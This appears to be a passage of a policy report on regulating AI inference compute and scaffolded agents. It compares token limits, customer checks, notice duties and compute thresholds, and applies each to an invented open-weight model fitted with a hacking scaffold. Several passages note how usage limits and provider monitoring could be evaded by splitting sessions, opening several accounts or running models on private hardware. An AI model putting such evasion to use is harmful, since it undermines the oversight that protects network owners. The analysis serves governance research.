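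Suppose a translation company processes a million documents a month, at 2,000 tokens each. A limit of 10 million tokens per task would not affect it. But a monthly limit per customer would have to be at least 2 billion tokens to avoid restricting the company, and that would allow an attacker 40 hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each.

A software company might have the opposite problem. An agent rewriting its old payroll system could use 60 million tokens on that job and hardly any for the rest of the month. The per-task limit would stop this harmless project, but the monthly limit would not.

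Per-task limits are easy to evade because the provider sees a series of calls and has to guess which ones belong together. A scaffold can save its notes, end the session and start another. This may improve the results, since Liu and colleagues found that three shorter sessions beat one long one on a packing puzzle. Someone could evade a per-customer limit by opening several accounts or using several providers. Providers could catch some of this by sharing records, but that would further reduce customers' privacy.

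Either limit would be more tolerable if exceeding it led to a check instead of a refusal. The translation company could identify itself and describe its business once, then carry on. An attacker could lie, but the provider could then compare the stated purpose with the pattern of use.

Providers already limit how fast customers can use their models, but this is a weak substitute for either limit. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens per minute in May 2026, and its highest standard tier allowed up to 10 million. At those rates, feeding 50 million tokens to a model would take about 28 hours on the lowest tier and five minutes on the highest.

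### Customer checks by compute providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies be required to know who their customers are, as banks are. The scheme was aimed at customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and it left out inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed that cloud companies log all use under a verified identity and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified.

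In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud companies can probably tell training from inference and count the compute each customer uses, but mostly cannot tell which model a customer is running without looking at confidential code or data. For example, a company may know that a customer has run inference on 500 chips for a month, but not whether the chips served a hospital's assistant or a hacking agent. Ansari warns in the hardware paper that even training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the computing they involve becomes more similar.

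The biggest trial of regulating inference compute so far is the American rule on remote computing, which took effect only in November 2026 and applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, whatever the customer runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had earlier set one threshold for training and another for data centers able to perform 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before much could be learned from it.

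These checks work best when customers need many connected chips, as they do for training. Ord expects the checks to work less well for inference, which customers can spread across smaller data centers and more suppliers. Companies that host a model, rather than only renting out chips, at least know which model each customer is using.

### Duties on downstream developers

A downstream developer fine-tunes a model that another company trained, or adds a scaffold to it. *Beyond Training* cites work by Williams and colleagues, who would begin with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before regulating downstream developers directly. That order makes sense for flaws in the model, which the original developer is better placed to find, but less sense when the danger comes from a scaffold the original developer has never seen.

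A narrow duty to give notice of major changes, modeled on the American rules for new uses of chemicals, could cover this case. The downstream developer would measure and report the change, and the model's provider could check the report against its own usage records.

Free scaffolds, and scaffolds that a model improves for itself, have no seller. The duty to give notice would therefore have to fall on whoever runs a model with a scaffold, as well as on whoever sells the combination.

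A notice rule for model configurations would apply to many more people than rules based on large training runs. Caputo observes that training-run rules have kept the burden on a few wealthy companies and away from ordinary users, and worries that this advantage will disappear if capability comes from other sources. Thousands of small firms connect models to calendars, databases and email. A notice rule would have to exempt nearly all of them, perhaps by covering only models that have already shown dangerous abilities in tests.

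### Defining the frontier by ability

Training thresholds are also starting to cover more models than their drafters expected. California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's lower threshold has the same problem. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code wrote that they had expected the chapter's duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

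Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing body, define the frontier by abilities relevant to the risks and update the definition regularly. She also wants the category to stay small, which could conflict with defining it by those abilities. If 40 models can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a definition based on that danger has to include all 40. Limiting the category to the best few would drop last year's models as newer ones overtook them, even though the older models would be as dangerous as before.

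Ord considers a compromise that keeps training compute as the measure but adds a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP (a hundredth of California's threshold), for models trained to use a lot of inference. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, training a model to reason gave the same improvement as ten times more training compute, which would support lowering the threshold by a factor of 10 rather than 100. The gain may be larger for hacking, where agents can use much longer runs.

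Ord notes that the EU's law already allows a threshold based on ability, whereas California's does not. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so developers would not know in advance whether such a threshold would cover it. Legislators could instead use training compute to decide which developers must prepare for tests, then use the results to decide on stricter duties. The law would still need another way to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, such as a power to order tests of any model that scores unusually well on public benchmarks. A threshold based on ability would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned. Independent tests by CAISI would help with this if CAISI chose the tools and token budget.

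### Privacy, private hardware and constant change

Counting a customer's tokens reveals little more than a bill does, but reading the prompts could reveal a patient's illness or a client's legal strategy. Ansari considers routine query monitoring closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unclear how much of it existing privacy laws would allow. Supporters can reply that most checks need only the customer's identity and amount of usage, and that the provider could keep the text to itself unless an investigator had specific grounds to see it. This would protect most customers, but usage totals are not always enough to tell a busy software company from an attacker, so some enforcement would require someone to read private conversations.

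Providers' controls also do not affect models run on private hardware. For these, Ansari would fall back on regulating the chips. One proposed design would let a chip prove that it had not performed certain operations, but the design is at an early stage and would not help with chips already in use. Controls on providers would still cover the strongest closed models, but not a patient attacker who has one target and enough hardware to run an open-weight model.

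Developers change configurations daily, so no regulator could approve every new version. A regulator could instead approve a range, such as a maximum token budget and a list of permitted kinds of tools, and require new tests only before a company goes beyond it. That would let companies fix bugs and rewrite instructions without asking permission. But models in the Self-Harness experiment improved a great deal without any retraining, so a system could become dangerous within its approved range. Ansari suggests borrowing from medicine, where regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug. AI companies would have to report serious incidents and repeat their tests at set intervals with the best scaffolds then available.

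## One scaffolded system under each regime

Laws on guns, chemicals, exports and AI all have to specify what they regulate, what triggers a duty, who bears it, and what happens when someone combines lawful parts into something dangerous. They differ most in how they treat such combinations.

| Case | Regulated thing | Trigger | Who must act | Lawful parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Control Act | Complete guns, frames and receivers | Making, importing or dealing | Makers, importers and dealers | A kit can count as a gun if a buyer can readily finish it |
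| Machine gun rules | Machine guns and conversion parts | Making, possession or transfer | Anyone who makes, has or transfers one | A full set of parts counts as a machine gun |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals, with closer checks on listed ones | Purpose, or quantity per year | Governments, and companies through national law | Each part of a weapon counts, even in separate storage |
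| American rules on new uses of chemicals | Designated uses | A plan to begin the use | Manufacturer or processor | Notice is due if the result is a designated use |
| EU chemicals authorisation | Uses of listed substances | Use after the sunset date | Supplier or user | A use outside the authorisation needs its own |
| American rule on hacking tools | Tools that direct intrusion software | Export, depending on country, buyer and known purpose | Exporter | Adding encryption does not remove the limit on unauthorized use |
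| American rule on remote computing | Advanced chips | Knowledge that a data center will serve certain companies above a set capacity | Chip exporter or data center | Linked data centers count as one |
| June 2026 order | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Access by a foreign person | Anthropic | Same license, with or without hacking safeguards |
| EU AI Act, models | General-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, with heavier duties above 10^25 or by designation | Model provider, or a firm that makes a large change | A scaffold adds no training compute |
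| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems with listed purposes | Sale or use, from December 2027 | System provider and deployer | A firm that gives a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider |
| California and New York | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | The developer must consider outside scaffolds, but a firm that only builds them has no duties |

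Most of these duties fall on makers and sellers. The machine gun rules and the chemical weapons ban also apply to someone who only has the parts, and they address combinations more directly than the other regimes do.

Such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies have little in common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, finds that researchers often use the analogy for purposes that do not depend on similarity, such as warning about what will not work for AI. Applying each design to the same AI system is one way to find out what would not work.

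### The cost of one task

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with 70 billion active parameters (those used to process each token). Training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Another firm sells a scaffold that gives the model a command line and lets it use 50 million tokens per task. Security companies buy the scaffold to test their clients' networks. In trials, the model and scaffold together break into a simulated corporate network in one in four attempts, but they never succeed with only 2.5 million tokens.

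A model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The cost of a task is therefore:

2 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (5 × 10^7 tokens) = 7 × 10^18 FLOP

| Work | FLOP | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 7 × 10^18 | About a millionth |
| Ten tasks | 7 × 10^19 | About a hundred-thousandth |
| A million tasks | 7 × 10^24 | Seven-eighths |

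Training used far more compute than one task does because the model processed far more text in training. The European Commission suggests estimating training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which implies about 19 trillion training tokens. That is 380,000 times the token budget for one task, and each training token takes three times as much compute.

An attacker needs far fewer than a million tasks. If the attempts are independent, ten give a 94% chance of at least one break-in.

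The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) gives the compute for attention, in FLOP per token, as 4 × context length × number of layers × the combined width of the attention heads. If the invented model has 80 layers and a combined width of 8,192, attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model once the context reaches about 53,000 tokens. With an average context of 100,000 tokens, a task would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly three times the simple estimate.

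Attention can use most of the compute when the context is longer. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates that when a 405-billion-parameter model processes a million tokens at once, attention takes 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP and the parameters only 8.1 × 10^17. But even by the higher figure, one task for the invented system uses only a few millionths of the training compute.

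### What each design would catch

The model is below both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the scaffold adds no training compute. In the EU it is an ordinary general-purpose model because it falls just under the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25. If the developer trained the model on a larger model's answers, the larger model's training compute does not count toward the total.

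A developer that releases its model under a qualifying open-source license also does not have to prepare the usual information for companies that build systems with the model. The scaffold firm may therefore know little about the model it is making more capable.

A legislator could add inference compute to the total. The model would then cross 10^25 FLOP after about 286,000 tasks, even if they were all harmless bug fixes, while the ten attempts an attacker needs would barely change the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar problem with models that keep learning after release. If all the compute used to run them counted as training, the threshold would cover so many models that crossing it would indicate little about their abilities.

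*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes instead converting a model's extra inference into the additional training it is worth, so that enough extra inference would put the model over the threshold. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord reports that ten times as much inference is often worth three to ten times as much training. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase. By that range, the invented model would perform like one limited to 2.5 million tokens but trained with 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It would clearly exceed the EU's threshold and might exceed California's.

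The conversion requires regulators to agree on a normal amount of inference, which varies by task. It also works poorly for open weights, because the developer can't control how many tokens the scaffold uses. Ord's simpler threshold of 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference could cover this model, but it would also cover many that nobody has connected to hacking tools.

A "readily converted" test comes closer to capturing the danger. To convert the model, a customer has to install the scaffold and find some hardware. One Nvidia H100 chip running at 10% of its peak speed needs about 20 hours for a task, so a server with eight of them could make ten attempts in roughly a day. If the scaffold was on sale before the developer published the weights, a regulator could require the developer to test the combination first. If the scaffold appeared a year later, the test would reveal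 the danger only after thousands of people had downloaded the model. The commentator in Fortune would replace one-time certification with continuous evaluation in the real world, but nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model.

The law could instead treat the scaffold firm like a seller of gun kits and cover packages that contain both the weights and the scaffold. But the firm could sell the scaffold alone and let customers download the weights for free, just as a shop can sell a barrel without a background check.

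Under a purpose test, a security company may use the system with its client's consent, but a thief may not. The amount of compute they use does little to distinguish them. The thief's ten attempts take 7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a translation company running 2 billion tokens a month through the same model uses four times as much. A reporting threshold low enough to include the thief would also include many ordinary businesses, and the thief could run the model on private hardware and report nothing. Prosecutors could still use the purpose test after an attack, or before one if investigators found a list of targets.

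Requiring notice of a new use would do more. If the developer had described and tested the model only as a chatbot, the scaffold firm would have to report the command line and the token budget before its first sale. A regulator could then repeat the trials and limit who may buy the scaffold. The rule would accomplish nothing if the developer had described the model as suitable for any software task. It would also be hard to enforce if the firm gave the scaffold away, since every user would then have to file a notice, and attackers would not file one.

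An end-use control would require the scaffold firm to refuse a foreign buyer if it knew the buyer planned to break into networks without permission. It would not apply to a thief in the firm's own country. The model's developer would have no customers to check, and American export controls generally exempt published software.

Duties on frontier developers would probably not cover the system either. California's and New York's laws apply to this developer only if it has also begun to train a larger model, and even then their main reporting duties concern models above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could cover the developer if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI, and its reports would then include major new capabilities in its smaller models. The scaffold firm would still have no duties.

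*The Open Weight Paradox* recommends making commercial distributors of open-weight models liable for foreseeable harm, following the EU's revised law on product liability. Such liability could help a client whose network the scaffold damaged by mistake. It is less suited to a deliberate attack, because a hacking tool that does what its buyer wants is not obviously defective.

### When the company keeps the weights

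A company that runs the model on its own servers can count tokens, identify customers and cut them off. How much it knows about the whole system depends on who builds the scaffold. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the developer, the company that runs the model, the user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold for it. One party may fill all four roles.

| Design | Hosted, with the provider's scaffold | Hosted, with another firm's scaffold | Internal use only |
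|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Readily converted" test | Unnecessary, because the system is already complete | Works if the provider tests with scaffolds its customers use | Works only if the law covers possession |
| Purpose and quantity | The provider can compare the two | The provider knows the quantity, and the scaffold firm may know the purpose | Inspectors need access to the company |
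| Notice of a new use | The provider files it | The scaffold firm files it, and the provider can check it | The company files it, if the law covers its own use |
| End-use control | The provider checks the customer | Both companies must check | Little to check, except perhaps access by foreign staff |
| Duties on large developers | Cover the system if the provider is large enough | Cover the provider, but not the scaffold firm | Can apply before any release |

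When the model's provider also supplies the scaffold, EU law makes it the provider of both the model and the system. This adds few obligations here, because the model is below 10^25 FLOP and a hacking agent is generally not a high-risk system. But this version is the easiest to regulate well, because the same company chooses the tools, sets the token budget and knows the customers. The law could therefore require it to test the product as sold.

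If another firm supplies the scaffold, neither company sees everything. The model's provider sees requests and token counts, while the scaffold firm knows which tools the agent has and who bought it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that inference is hard to count in such cases because several parties can run parts of a task in parallel, and one agent can store intermediate results that another later uses without knowing their source. The scaffold could use 10 million tokens from each of five companies that host the model, and none of them would see that the task took 50 million.

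A duty like the one American chemicals law places on suppliers would help only if the model's provider could find out about an unreported new use.

In this version, if the model's developer clearly excludes the EU market but the scaffold firm sells its system there anyway, the European Commission's guidelines treat the scaffold firm as the provider of the model. This is odd because even a large gain in capability from the scaffold would not normally make the firm the provider.

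In the last version, the company sells nothing and uses the agent only to look for weaknesses in its own network. Some internal use counts as placing a model on the EU market, but it is debatable whether a security check does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the Act could also cover internal deployment through its rules on "putting into service", which include supplying a system for one's own use. Even then, the system rules would impose few requirements on an agent that is not high-risk.

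*AI Behind Closed Doors* finds that other industries face stricter controls before sale. In the United States, a company can research a new chemical without giving EPA the usual notice only if it makes no more than the research reasonably requires, assesses the health risks and warns its workers. To test the market, it must apply for an exemption and state the maximum quantity, how many people will receive the chemical and how long the trial will last. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and accidents.

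A similar rule for the hypothetical agent could limit its token budget, the number of employees who may use it and the networks it can reach. The network limit matters most, because the main danger is that the agent attacks a system outside the test. A rule based only on the company's purpose would not prevent such an attack, since the company may lawfully test its own network.

### What rules on objects require

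Rules on objects have worked best when officials could count and trace the objects and the objects were hard to copy. Gun receivers meet these conditions reasonably well, and other jurisdictions have made the same choice as the United States. EU law puts receivers under the same rules as complete guns, according to *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026). The paper tests whether AI can turn a photograph of a restricted object into a usable 3D model, which could make such objects easier to copy.

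Weapons treaties have relied on large objects and fixed sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that governments have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Wasil and colleagues describe how START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let each side station inspectors at certain facilities around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to carry a controlled item. By contrast, the invented model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a memory card.

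Chips are a much better match. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), compute is appealing as a regulatory measure partly because officials can quantify it, detect it and deny access to it, and because few companies make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that advanced chips resemble nuclear material in several of these respects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches an agreement under which each advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier and governments would report its location.

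Such a register could help detect the invented system at scale. A million tasks a year would take about 2,200 H100s running at 10% of peak speed, roughly three times the limit in the American rule on remote computing. The register would not reveal a thief who used one registered server for a day. Chip counts and compute thresholds therefore suit dangers that require a lot of hardware, such as training a frontier model or running thousands of agents at once, but are poor protection against a single break-in.

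An article in Tech Policy Press argues for banning open-weight models that fail a safety review. It likens the objection that bad actors would download them anyway to the gun lobby's line that a gun ban would leave only outlaws with guns. The comparison is partly fair, because a ban would stop large companies from hosting the model and make it less convenient to obtain, as gun laws do with guns. But one surviving copy of the weights could supply everyone again, so a review before publication would accomplish much more than a ban afterward.

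### What rules on purposes require

A rule on purposes can cover any object, but enforcing it requires an investigator and evidence of intent. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear program in 2002. International inspectors then examined the sites and found that Iran had broken its obligations. Without the inspectors' access, governments would have had little more than the group's accusation.

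Nobody has comparable access to AI companies. The chemical weapons inspectorate published a report on AI in March 2026, but it cannot make a company submit its model evaluations for outside review, according to another article in Tech Policy Press. An AI inspectorate would need that power, along with access to usage records and the ability to repeat a test with the original tools and token budget.

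Intent is harder to establish when lawful and unlawful work look alike. A security tester may run the same commands as a thief, but only the tester can show the network owner's permission. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is therefore too pessimistic about hacking when it describes civilian and weapons uses as inseparable in AI, though partly separable in chemistry, biology and nuclear technology. Providers of the hosted versions of the invented system could ask for proof of permission and limit the agent to the networks it covers. With open weights, investigators may have nothing to examine until someone reports a break-in.

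The same paper observes that chemical and biological weapons have had limited military value, which made restraint easier. A system that finds weaknesses in networks is valuable to companies, armies and criminals, so a purpose rule for AI would probably face more evasion than the chemical weapons ban has.

Rules requiring notice and end-use controls need less access than full inspections, but they depend on a company that knows about the change or the customer and has something to lose by lying. The scaffold firm is such a company as long as it sells its product. Duties on large developers depend on the danger appearing first at a few companies, which is realistic for a new frontier model but not for the invented system, which a small firm assembled from a model anyone could download.
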